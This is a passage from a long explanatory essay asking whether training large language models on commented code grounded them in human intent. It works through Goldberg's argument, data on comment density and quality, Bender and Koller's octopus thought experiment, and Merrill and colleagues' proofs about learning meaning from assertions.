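# Did training on code ground large language models in human intent?

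## What is the claim, and what does grounding mean in it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, and researchers have long disputed how much a program trained only on writing can understand about the world or the people who use it. Computer code is unusual among this writing because a machine can run it. Programmers also often leave a note in plain language beside the code to explain what it does, so a model trained on such files gets both a description and the thing it describes.

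*Some remarks on Large Language Models*, by the computational linguist Yoav Goldberg (2023), treats this pairing as important. Goldberg wrote it in January 2023, some weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, partly to explain why ChatGPT had surprised him. He used to tell audiences that a perfect predictor of text would need the intelligence of a person, and he had also said that a really huge language model would not "solve everything". ChatGPT then handled every problem of language understanding he had had in mind. He explained this by arguing that ChatGPT was no longer a language model in the old sense. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had learned (as far as outsiders knew) from text that people had written for their own purposes. Goldberg counted three additions between GPT-3 and ChatGPT: instructions, code and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He called his account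 of them "hand-wavy" and hoped to turn it into a formal argument some day.

### The three additions

Understanding the additions requires knowing how the model was trained before them. A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model turns each token into a list of numbers and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, to make that token more probable in that place and the others less. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels because the correct next token is already in the text.

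After "the colour of the sky is", the training procedure raises the probability of "blue" without ever presenting a sky. Goldberg's starting point is that a model that has only text can relate the symbol "blue" to other symbols but not to anything outside the text. According to an older and much disputed argument, such a model therefore has no access to meaning or to what a speaker is trying to achieve.

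Goldberg's first remedy was instruction tuning. Human annotators write both a request, such as to summarize a passage, and the response, and developers add many such examples to the training data. The model still predicts the next token, but in these examples a real summary reliably follows the word "summarize." Goldberg thought this tied the word to the task and helped the model learn what a user who asks for a summary wants. He raised the objection that the web must already contain plenty of summaries with the word "summary" nearby, but answered that direct instruction is easier to learn from, just as being told "this is a dog" teaches more than overhearing other people talk about dogs.

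Code came next, and here an example helps. A comment is natural-language text inside a program that the computer ignores; a docstring is a comment that describes a whole function, a function being a named piece of program that does one job. The following three lines shorten an example from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex:

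```
def incr_list(l):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The first line names the function and its input, a list called `l`. The second line is the docstring, written for human readers. The third line adds 1 to each element of the list and returns the result, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. Deleting the docstring would not change what the function returns.

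Goldberg argued that such a file puts two systems into one stream of text. The programmer describes a concept or an intent in the human language and implements it in the programming language. He called this "another very direct form of grounding" and an explicit "form to meaning pairing", that is, a piece of language together with what it means. He also offered the hypothesis that OpenAI had trained its newest models on execution, using pairs of programs and their outputs. He thought this was an even stronger form of grounding because it supplies "denotations", the things that expressions stand for. For example, the denotation of `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` would be the list [2, 3, 4].

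RLHF interested Goldberg least, and he described it slightly wrongly. He wrote that the model observes two people in conversation, one of whom plays the AI. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (2022), trainers did write such conversations, but for an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, which belongs with instruction tuning. RLHF began when trainers ranked several alternative answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The error does not affect what Goldberg says about code, but it draws attention to a difference he does not discuss. Annotators write instructions and trainers rank answers to show a model what people want, whereas programmers wrote comments for one another, years before anyone thought of training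 a chatbot on them. If those comments taught models anything about intent, the programmers did not plan it.

ChatGPT was undoubtedly trained partly on code. According to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), OpenAI described GPT-3.5, the series from which it made ChatGPT, as models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. That description doesn't give the share of code in the blend or the share of comments in the code. GPT-3's data presumably included some code too, since Chen and colleagues noticed that it could write simple programs from docstrings although nobody had explicitly trained it to. But GPT-3 solved none of the 164 hand-written problems in their test, while Codex, after further training on Python files from 54 million public repositories, solved 28.8% with a single attempt at each. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5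 therefore increased the amount of code in training rather than introducing it. Because instructions, code and RLHF all reached the public together in ChatGPT, its success can't be used to determine which of them was responsible.

### Grounding in objects, actions, execution and wants

Grounding, in the broad sense Goldberg needs, is a connection between symbols and something outside the text. Authors differ widely on what that something is. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in language technology use the word for any linking of text to data or to a non-textual medium such as images, whereas cognitive scientists use it for the process by which two speakers establish the shared information they need to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions: a word may be tied to its referent in the world, to sensory and motor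 experience, to other words, to an understanding speakers have worked out between them, or to a store of facts.

Goldberg moves between several of these. He starts with the missing real-world item behind the word "blue" and ends with a program that carries out someone's intent. Lacking the item a word refers to is a different problem from lacking a connection to intent, and a commented program might fix one without fixing the other. For code, it is enough to distinguish four things.

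Grounding in objects connects a word like "block" to blocks. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the lack of such grounding with a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more Chinese. Grounding in actions connects a phrase like "pick up" to the act of picking something up. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, had both kinds of grounding on a small scale. When a user typed a command to pick up a big red block, the program moved a virtual block in a virtual scene, because Winograd had specified by hand which features and movements the words corresponded to.

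Grounding in execution ties a phrase such as "incremented by 1" to what happens when a program runs, meaning the states it passes through and the output it gives. The commented function falls just short of this because it contains the program but no run of it. Unless outputs also appear in the data, a model gets two texts about an operation, the comment and the code, but not the operation itself. A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected that code is only another, simpler language. Finally, grounding in what people want ties an utterance to its communicative intent, which is what the speaker or writer wants to achieve with it.

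So the three lines of `incr_list` provide some grounding for execution and perhaps for wants, but none for dogs or the colour blue. Another reader made much the same complaint about instruction tuning. He or she granted that a model could ground "summarise" and "translate", which are things one does to text, but asked whether it could ever ground "floor", "chair" or "dog". Goldberg replied to such questions that he thought grounding in these models was partial and that he had no way to judge how far it went. He added that he did not find grounding all that interesting, since models evidently do a great deal without it. He holds the claim less firmly than the phrase "very direct form of grounding" suggests on its own.

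Chandu and colleagues draw one more distinction that bears on wants in particular. In static grounding, the link between words and data is given in advance, as when a program answers a question about the weather from a database. In dynamic grounding, the two parties build that link by asking, clarifying and explaining until they agree. A comment in a file is static because nobody can ask the programmer what she meant. Chandu and colleagues think the field should prioritize dynamic grounding because it is closer to how people actually communicate. OpenAI acknowledged that early ChatGPT was weak at this. It wrote that the model should ideally have asked a question when a query was ambiguous, but that its models "usually guess what the user intended".

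### Three senses of intent

"A programmer's comment expresses an intent" can mean at least three things, and the claim about code is much stronger under some of these meanings than under others.

On the weakest reading, "intent" means the function that the docstring describes. Whoever wrote the docstring above wanted code that adds one to each element, and the last line does exactly that. Anyone can check that the code matches the docstring by running the function. Goldberg writes of intents that programs realise, and his example supports this reading best.

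The programmer had a purpose in writing the function. Perhaps they had a list of positions numbered from zero, as in Python, and wanted to print it for customers who count from one. The docstring doesn't include this purpose, and the code would be the same if the purpose were different. A comment elsewhere in the program may explain it.

People also have wishes they leave unstated because they seem obvious, such as that the function should leave the original list unchanged, should not take an hour, and should not delete any files. In an example from Chandu and colleagues, a person who feels cold asks an agent for a blue coat. The agent should infer that the person wants a warm coat and that a formal one will not do, though the request mentions only the colour. A comment cannot include such a wish without stating it, but the code sometimes shows a trace of one. For example, `incr_list` builds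 a new list and leaves the original unchanged, which the docstring does not strictly require.

People who say that an assistant understands what they want are usually praising it for getting their purpose and unstated wishes right. A commented program is most informative about a third thing, the function described, which is the easiest of the three to get right. If a model can turn descriptions into working functions, we should therefore be slow to conclude that it also understands purposes and unstated wishes.

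### What would have to be true

Goldberg's sentence also runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. For code to have grounded language models in human intent, all of the following must hold:

1. Information: pairs of comments and code contain information about what people intend.
2. Learning: models that train on such pairs learn this information, and do not get by on shallower regularities that happen to predict the next token well enough.
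3. Transfer: what they learn carries over to requests that have nothing to do with programming, such as a request for advice or for a letter to a landlord.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. One can check the information claim without any model, by looking at what programmers write in comments. The learning claim needs tests of what trained models can do with a description and what their internal activations encode about a program. The natural test of the transfer claim is an ablation, an experiment in which developers remove one ingredient and measure what changes. Here they would train two models that are alike except that one gets no code, and compare them on tasks in ordinary language. The familiar view that code made models better at reasoning is also a transfer claim, but it concerns a different ability, so it could be true even if the claim about intent is false.

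Codex solved 28.8% of problems from their docstrings, which shows that it had learned something about the relation between descriptions and programs. This supports the learning claim in the weakest sense of intent. Chen and colleagues also report that Codex had difficulty with docstrings that describe long chains of operations and with matching operations to the right variables, so its grasp of that relation was patchy. The result provides no evidence about transfer because the test contained only programming problems.

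### How much code models train on

Code now typically makes up about 10 to 30% of the pretraining corpus in general-purpose models, according to Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They give no source for the range, and only some of the mixtures that developers have published fall within it. Meta's Llama 3 does, with 17% code, according to figures collected in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025). Of the three open mixtures compared in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), SmolLM3 is within the range at 12.0%, while OLMo 3 (7.1%) and Marin (6.1%) are below it, all measured in the first training stage. Code's share has grown over time within the Llama family, as the first LLaMA model reportedly took just 4.5% of its data from the code-hosting site GitHub, according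 to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024).

Goldberg's argument depends on code together with language, which these percentages don't quite measure. A corpus could be 30% code and have hardly any comments. Zhao and colleagues count only standalone programs as code, and strip the comments and explanations from them. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that mix code with prose in a separate category. Few published mixtures are this exact, and you usually can't tell from the percentage of code how much description came with it.

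Some developers no longer rely on programmers' habits for descriptions of code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens, including datasets that add summaries, task descriptions and commit messages (the short notes with which programmers record a change) to raw code. Goldberg, whose native language is Hebrew, worried that if training on code together with language matters as much as he believes, it is one more barrier to building comparable models for languages other than English.

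## How could comments paired with programs teach a model what people want?

Goldberg counts instructions and code as separate additions to the training data, but a model learns from both by predicting the response that follows a request or the program that follows a description. If an annotator's request can teach a model what "summarize" means, a docstring should be able to teach it what "incremented by 1" means, and programmers have written millions of docstrings.

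### Predicting a program from its comment

The training software turns the probability that the model gave each token into a loss, a number that is larger the less the model expected the token. Measured in bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token with a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, and a token the model was certain of costs nothing. Adding up the tokens of a program gives the loss on the whole program:

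loss on the code = −log₂ p(code | comment)

The vertical bar means "given", and the comment is part of what is given simply because it comes earlier in the file. Training reduces this loss, so it favours any change that helps the model make better use of the comment, especially where the code would otherwise be hard to predict. Replacing "code" with "response" and "comment" with "instruction" gives the formula for instruction tuning.

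An invented example shows how much a comment can be worth. Suppose a function has the uninformative name `f` and takes a list called `numbers`. Four bodies seem equally likely to the model: one returns the largest number, one the smallest even number, one the sum of the even numbers, and one the largest even number. The programmer wrote the last of these, with a docstring above it:

```
def f(numbers):
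    """Return the largest even number."""
    return max(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

Without the docstring, the right body has a probability of 0.25, which gives a loss of 2 bits. If the docstring raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits, a reduction of about 1.85 bits. To get that reduction, the model has to connect "largest" with `max`, and "even" with `n % 2 == 0`, which tests whether dividing by 2 leaves no remainder. It could do this for a single function by memorizing the file. But "largest" and "even" appear in many functions, in different combinations, and a connection that works in all of them reduces the total loss far more than memorizing one file. Goldberg's argument depends on models finding general connections like these.

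If the programmer had called the function `largest_even` instead of `f`, the model could have made most of the saving from the name, and the docstring would have added very little.

The shared formula is easy to overinterpret because it fits any text in which one part helps to predict another, such as a recipe under its title or a French sentence beside its English translation. It explains how a model could learn an intent that a comment expresses, but not how it could learn one that the comment lacks. Comments also differ from instructions in that programmers often write them after the code, and many aren't phrased as commands, though some are, such as "Return the largest even number".

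Goldberg also notes that in instruction data a word like "summarize" always comes at the beginning of the text. Docstrings share some of this regularity, since in Python they always come between the line that names the function and the body.

### When the comment is wrong, late or incomplete

Suppose someone later changes `f` to return the smallest even number without updating the docstring. If the model still assigns 0.9 to the body that fits the docstring and divides the other 0.1 equally among the other bodies, the actual body gets a probability of 0.033. The loss is then 4.9 bits, which is 2.9 bits more than with no comment. Training on such files would teach the model to rely on comments less.

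The saving shrinks as comments are wrong more often, but occasional errors don't eliminate it. With the same four equally likely bodies, and a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies, comments that pick out the right body nine times in ten save 1.37 bits on average. Comments that are right six times in ten save 0.4 bits. Comments that are right one time in four save nothing, because they are no more accurate than chance.

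A comment that comes after the code can't help the model predict the code, which has already added its 2 bits to the loss. Instead, the code makes the comment easier to predict. The total reduction in loss is the same in either order, because the probability of the pair equals both p(comment) × p(code | comment) and p(code) × p(comment | code). But when the code comes first, the model learns to describe programs, whereas a person who wants something done needs a model that can go from the description to the program. Documentation comments mostly come above the code, which is the useful order. Short comments inside a function are less regular. In *Towards Automated Detection of Inline Code Comment Smells*, Oztas, Torun and Tüzün (2025) had to match each comment with its code by hand, and the right line was sometimes above the comment and sometimes below it.

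In *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments*, Louis and Barr (2018) measured the reverse direction, how much code helps a model predict comments. They trained small neural networks on three million pairs, each a Java method (Java's term for a function) and one sentence from the comment above it. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. On new comments, a network given only comments reached a perplexity of 9.87, while one that also received the code reached 5.31, a reduction of about 0.9 bits per comment token. Most of the reduction required the body of the method. With only the signature, the line that gives the method's name and inputs, perplexity was 8.26, a reduction of about a quarter of a bit.

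Two texts carry the same amount of information about each other, so the 0.9 bits also give some idea of how much comments could help in predicting code. The estimate is rough, partly because the networks were given at most 50 tokens of each method. The figure might also be lower with a stronger model of comments alone, or higher with a model that made better use of the code.

Most comments, even accurate ones, are incomplete. The docstring of `f` doesn't cover a list with no even numbers, such as an empty list, but the program still has to do something with one. As written above, it stops with an error, because Python's `max` has nothing to compare. Another programmer might add `default=None`, so that the function returns the special value `None` and the rest of the program continues. Such choices are the closest ordinary code comes to recording unstated wishes, and a model that trains on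 many functions like these can learn what programmers usually do in cases their descriptions leave out.

But the program only determines what happens, which may not be what anyone wanted. Whoever wrote `f` may never have thought about empty lists. Sometimes the comment has to supply information that the code lacks. For example, Louis and Barr reproduce a method from the Android project that looks up a registration number and returns an empty string if it finds none. Only the comment explains that an empty result means the registration has failed.

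### Two channels in one file

In *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) described code much as Goldberg did nearly three years later. They wanted to explain why code is so much more predictable than ordinary prose, and they proposed that code combines two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer will do. The natural-language channel consists of comments and identifiers, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. The computer ignores this second channel, which is there to help people understand the program, while human readers use both.

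The theory borrows a model of communication from psycholinguistics, in which a writer turns a meaning into text and a reader turns the text back into a meaning. Errors can occur at either step. A human reader can interpret the text in several ways, some more probable than others. People avoid working through code line by line if they can, so they guess its meaning from names, comments and familiar patterns. For example, they will assume that a function called `quicksort` sorts, and will be right if the name is accurate. Once the compiler and platform are fixed, a machine can read the code in only one way, with a probability of 1.0. The writer can still introduce errors, which are called bugs.

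This makes Goldberg's "form to meaning pairing" more precise. A comment can be read in several ways, but the program beside it has only one meaning. In a French–English pair, both halves are open to interpretation. However, the program's meaning is fixed by the machine that runs it, and training normally gives the model only the program's text.

Goldberg wrote of "two separate systems" in the stream of text, but Casalnuovo and colleagues hold that the channels are never truly separate. A programmer chooses the names, comments and structure of the code together, with both human readers and the machine in mind, and usually combines them in a conventional way. Nearly everyone writes `i + 1` rather than `1 + i`, although the machine treats them alike. Conventions like these affect Goldberg's argument because the pairing is easier to learn when the same idea tends to appear with the same words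 and code.

Identifiers also make it easier to learn the wrong thing. They bring human language into the program, so a model can reduce its loss by matching the words of a comment with the same words in a name, without any grasp of what the code does. Surface patterns let Louis and Barr's network predict one comment almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.12, although three of the four human judges decided that the comment didn't follow from the code. The comment warned that two variables were positions in a list of results and not primary keys, and the network failed to capture the importance of the "not". Today's models are vastly larger, but their training data still contains shared words that they can match in this way. The theory is a short proposal about human programmers and the tools they use, and its extension to what language models learn is an inference.

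### Where programmers record what they want

People also write down what a program is for in places other than comments. To continue the invented example, suppose `f` is part of an app for delivery drivers, and the largest even number marks the last house on one side of a street.

| Place | Invented example | What kind of intent it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | "Return the largest even number." | The function described, occasionally its purpose |
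| Identifier | `last_house_on_even_side` | The function described, or a hint of the purpose |
| Test | `assert f([]) is None` | A wish the docstring left unstated, for one input |
| Commit message | "Stop crashing on streets with no even houses" | The purpose of a change |
| Issue thread | "The app closes whenever I open Mill Lane" | What a user wants, before anyone knows which code would provide it |

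Names in a program can record distinctions that the compiler doesn't check. Casalnuovo and colleagues mention programs that store both usernames and passwords as strings of characters. Because both have the same type, the compiler can't detect the mistake if a password ends up where a username should be. Only the names show that the programmer meant to keep them apart.

A test, which is code that checks other code, is in a sense the opposite of a docstring because it is exact but covers only a single case. Some docstrings contain something like a test. *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models* (Matskevich and Gordon, 2022) reproduces a docstring from the mathematics program SageMath with commands a user would type, followed by the output the program should print. So programmers were already writing a few of the program–output pairs that Goldberg suspected OpenAI of training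 on.

The intent in the table's lower entries is closer to what a person would ask of an assistant, but it is usually stored further from the code. Docstrings and names are in the same file as the function, while tests are usually in another file, commit messages are in the project's history, and issue threads are on a website. Training on one file at a time won't pair these last three with the function unless developers join them first, as some have done with commit messages to produce instruction data. Issue threads are also the only entry in which people routinely ask each other what they meant, a process Chandu and colleagues call dynamic grounding.

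### How much comment there is

*Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured comment density, the share of non-blank characters that are in comments, in the training data for StarCoder, an open programming model. The paper reports an average of 16.7% across ten languages, although the figures in its table average 16.4%. Python has the highest density at 21.9%, followed by Java at 19.2%, while PHP and TypeScript have the lowest at 12.1%. The comments in all ten languages total about 52 billion characters. Comments make up a similar share of tokens. When Song and colleagues deleted them from the Python files to test what a model loses without them, the data shrank by about a fifth, from 20.8 to 16.7 billion tokens.

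Other counts of open-source code give similar figures. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) cites an average comment density of 18.67% across 5,229 projects, which hardly varied with project or team size. Song and colleagues consider such densities too low and note that some high-quality projects exceed 40%.

However, comment density counts everything the computer ignores, and much of that has nothing to do with intent. Matskevich and Gordon collected about 2.47 million comments from 840 of the most popular Python projects on GitHub. Nearly half, 1.22 million, were duplicates. About 320,000 contained code or mathematics. Some of this was explanation, but much of it was old code that programmers had disabled by turning it into comments. Another 66,000 were copyright notices. One test file had more than a thousand comments that differed from each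 other by a word or two. Of the 208,524 files, 43,909 had no comments, though these were mostly short, averaging 47 lines. Model developers commonly remove duplicates before training, so a finished training corpus should be cleaner than this sample.

### What the comments are about

Guides to good programming tell people not to write comments that merely repeat the code, but many programmers do so anyway. Oztas and colleagues started from 2,447 inline comments, which are comments written inside a function, from eight popular Java and Python projects. Other researchers had already sorted these comments by hand and judged 758 of them, or 31%, to be obvious, meaning that they restated the code and added nothing.

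The share of comments that restate the code may be higher for comments on whole methods. Louis and Barr gave programmers 500 pairs of a method and a comment sentence, and asked whether they could verify the sentence from the method alone. A majority of the four judges agreed on 292 pairs, and in 237 of these (81%) the sentence followed from the code. The judges agreed only weakly, and the methods were all short, which makes restatement more likely. Even if none of the disputed sentences followed from the code, the share would be 47% of the whole sample.

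Comments that are plainly false seem to be much rarer. In the sample of inline comments, the researchers found 19 misleading ones, or 0.8%. They could have overlooked some, because an outdated comment is hard to recognize without knowing the project well. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* cites a figure from three open-source systems, in which 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the change to the corresponding code. Programmers who update a comment therefore tend to do it promptly, but the figure doesn't measure how often they change the code without updating the comment.

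The program can also be wrong when the comment is right. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024) describes a study of three large systems in which inconsistent changes to a function and its comments were likely to introduce bugs. In some of those cases, the comment may still have described what the programmer wanted after the program had stopped doing it. A model trained on such a pair has no way to determine which one matches the programmer's intent.

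Reviewers complain about missing and unclear comments more than these error rates would suggest. In a sample of 385 remarks from code reviews, *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) found that 22.3% concerned incomplete or inadequate documentation and 20.3% concerned bad identifiers. These percentages don't measure how much code has bad comments or names, but they do show that both are unreliable. Automatically filtering out bad comments is also difficult. The best conventional classifier that Oztas and colleagues trained sorted 69% of comments correctly. GPT-4, now an old model, got 34% right from the comments alone and 55% when it also received the relevant code.

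For Goldberg's purposes, a comment that restates the code is useful, even though a colleague who can read the code doesn't need it. A model that is still learning what "largest" means needs pairs like this, in which the description closely matches the program. Because few of the comments are false and many are literal, the data are well suited to teaching a model which words go with which operations.

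Comments are much less suited to teaching a model why anyone wanted the operation. Louis and Barr looked at 837 method comments that other researchers had labelled by purpose. Of these, 716 summarized what the method does and 95 explained how to use it. Only 14, fewer than 2%, gave the reason the code was written in a particular way. Rationale may be more common in inline comments, which this count left out.

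A comment from Amazon's software kit for Android contains both kinds of information. Its first and last sentences restate the name of the method, `getMinimumUploadPartSize`. The two in between explain that lowering the minimum splits an upload into more parts, and that too low a value slows the transfer down. A reader can gather from these that people want fast uploads. The body of the method is a single line that returns a stored number, and a model can predict that line from the name alone. The loss on the code therefore does almost nothing to train the model to use the sentences about speed. The model can still learn from those sentences as it does from any other English prose, but the code adds nothing to that learning.

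## Does a program supply meaning, or only more text?

A model could learn to predict programs from comments without learning what either means, since the loss on the code measures only how well the model predicts it. Similarly, a typesetter who reads neither English nor French might, after setting thousands of bilingual pages, learn to guess the French sentence from the English one beside it without knowing what either means.

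Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no system trained purely to predict text can learn meaning from form alone. Form here means any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Goldberg started from this argument and offered code as one way around it.

### Meaning as a link to intent

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) where people can use e to evoke i. For example, one pair might join "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish to have a particular window open. On this definition, understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

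An expression also has a standing meaning, the part of its meaning that stays the same wherever people use it. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits her intent. The listener infers that intent by combining the standing meaning with what he knows about the situation and the speaker. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party". The listener has to realize that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. Bender and Koller argue that text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn either the standing meanings or the intents.

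To show what the learner lacks, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Later, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with anything, so it sends the kind of praise that B used to send. If A finds the reply meaningful, she has supplied the meaning herself. When an angry bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

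Later language models have weakened this claim as a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

Julian Michael, in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), argues that Bender and Koller's octopus story illustrates what B has and the octopus lacks, and that nobody should use it as a test for models. Its behavioural claim is only that some test would eventually expose the octopus, and no list of successes can refute a claim that weak. Michael also presents the critics' argument that, because the octopus only has to produce text, it is hard to see why it couldn't in principle learn whatever function leads from A's messages to B's replies. Bender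 and Koller answer that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many exchanges. That answer works only against an octopus that memorizes exchanges rather than generalizing from them.

### Java without a machine

The argument is easier to make about programming languages because a program's meaning is easier to state. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but without a compiler, the lower-level bytecode it produces, or any sample inputs or outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program and give the result. They admit that the test seems "patently unfair", which is their point, since nothing in the training data shows how to run a program.

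In a companion case, a model gets a large amount of English and a very large collection of photographs, but nothing that links the two. Without that link, it fails when asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Bender and Koller use "intent" to mean what a speaker wants to achieve when they discuss English, but what the program does when they discuss Java. They justify this by pointing out that programming languages are designed to be unambiguous, so the difference between standing meaning and speaker's meaning matters less. But the difference still matters when a program has a bug. If the programmer of `incr_list` types `i - 1` by mistake, the function means subtraction under the Java definition, although she wanted addition.

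### Goldberg's reply

Goldberg answered the objection that nobody can learn anything meaningful from form alone by saying that current models don't train only on form. He described ChatGPT as a supervised model "with access to an external modality", a term researchers more often use for images or sound. In a commented file, the comments and the code interact, which provides the pairing that was missing between the English and the photographs.

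But a photograph isn't text. A program in a training corpus is, and nothing runs it while the model trains.

In a world where `+` makes a computer subtract and "incremented" means "made smaller", programmers could write `incr_list` and its docstring exactly as they stand. A million such pairs would teach a learner that "incremented" goes with `+`, but not whether it was in that world or ours. A learner who already knew the order of the numerals could tell from a single output, because a function that turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4] isn't subtracting. A real model has more to go on because its training data includes some outputs and a great deal of other English, which distinguish the two worlds in a way that the pairing of comments with code does not.

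Bender and Koller concede more to Goldberg than their slogan suggests. They exempt reading comprehension datasets from their argument because these specify how one piece of text relates to another in meaning, and a model might learn some aspects of meaning from that. They also discuss "tl;dr", which people write before summaries on the internet and which researchers have used to make models summarize. They allow that explicitly declaring what such a cue stands for may provide more than pure form. A docstring resembles such a declaration, since by convention it describes what the code below it does.

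On the other hand, they deny that meaning could be a relation between sentences and some "deep syntax", such as a diagram of how the parts of a sentence depend on each other in meaning. Such a diagram is another representation. A program that nobody runs seems much the same, since it restates what the comment described in a more exact notation. So a comment can get only as much grounding from a program as the model's understanding of that program already has. Unless the model has learned from text what programs do, the program connects the comment to more symbols rather than to execution.

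### What assertions can teach a perfect learner

Programmers leave evidence in text of what their programs do. A unit test might include the lines `x = 3` and `assert x == 3`, where `assert` stops the program if the statement after it is false. Programmers expect their assertions to pass, so most are probably true. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developers first equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding.

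Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* whether assertions would be enough for a learner with unlimited data to learn meaning from code. They proved a limit on such learning less than two years before Goldberg proposed code as a source of meaning.

The paper gives each expression a value, or denotation, in each context where it is valid. An expression's context is the text to its left and right. The learner can query an assertion oracle, a function that takes any two expressions and any context and returns 1 if the expressions have the same value there and 0 if they don't. Any real collection of unit tests covers far fewer comparisons, so a learner can't get anything from ordinary assertions that it couldn't get from the oracle.

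Merrill and colleagues count a learner as successful if it can emulate the language. An emulator uses the oracle to build a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which has no oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. It must be right for every pair of valid expressions in every context. The representations don't have to be the actual values, so the emulator could represent both `2+6` and `4+4` as "item 9", as long as it gave that label to no expression with a different value.

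Their positive result is that assertions are enough to emulate any strongly transparent language, meaning one where an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. The emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle until it finds one with the same value as the target. For both `2+6` and `4+4` it stops at `8`, so both get the same number, the position of `8` in the list. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the target expression itself.

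Python isn't strongly transparent, because `x + 6` has one value after `x = 2` and another after `x = 5`. Pronouns have the same effect in English. To show that emulation can then fail, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of Python-like languages with a built-in constant `M`. Each language contains programs like this one, simplified slightly:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

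The learner can see the number 7, which varies from program to program. `M` has the same value throughout a language, either a whole number or infinity, but the learner doesn't know which. Other programs in the language are identical except that they print `True` in place of `leq()`. The learner can choose any number in place of 7 and ask the oracle whether `leq()` and `True` are equal.

Suppose `M` is infinite and the learner tries 0, 10 and 1,000. The oracle returns 1 each time. It would do the same if `M` were 1,001, so the learner builds the same representations for both languages. But with 1,001 as the visible number, `leq()` equals `True` when `M` is infinite and not when `M` is 1,001. The procedure that compares the representations receives the same ones in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. More queries don't help, because `M` could always be one more than the largest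 number the learner tried. Therefore, no emulator that stops after finitely many queries can handle every language in the family.

This impossibility result depends on numbers with no upper limit, an `M` that may be infinite and a standard that allows no errors. Anyone who knows `M` can run all the programs easily. A learner who knew only that `M` was finite could count upwards until the oracle returned 0. If the visible numbers had an upper limit, Merrill and colleagues note, the learner could find all it needed to know about `M` by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a limit of a million. They also say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder. Later the same year, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that models of this kind might never understand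 language, but said they knew of no definitive reason to think so.

The theorems cover only assertions, so Goldberg's later claim about comments doesn't contradict them. The comment `# M is infinite` would give the learner the one fact that no finite number of assertions can establish. But the learner would already have to know what "infinite" means, and comments were supposed to help teach it what words mean.

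### Which kinds of grounding code could provide

An emulator that calls eight "item 9" has its equalities right, but nothing about it makes "item 9" stand for a number. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding problem for language models the vector grounding problem. The problem is how the lists of numbers, or vectors, inside a model could be about dogs or uranium without a person to interpret them. Commented code offers something towards most of the five kinds of grounding they distinguish:

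| Kind of grounding | What it connects | What commented code offers |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | Perhaps numbers, lists and files, but not dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and experiences of perceiving or moving | Nothing |
| Relational | A word and other words or symbols | A great deal, such as "largest" with `max` |
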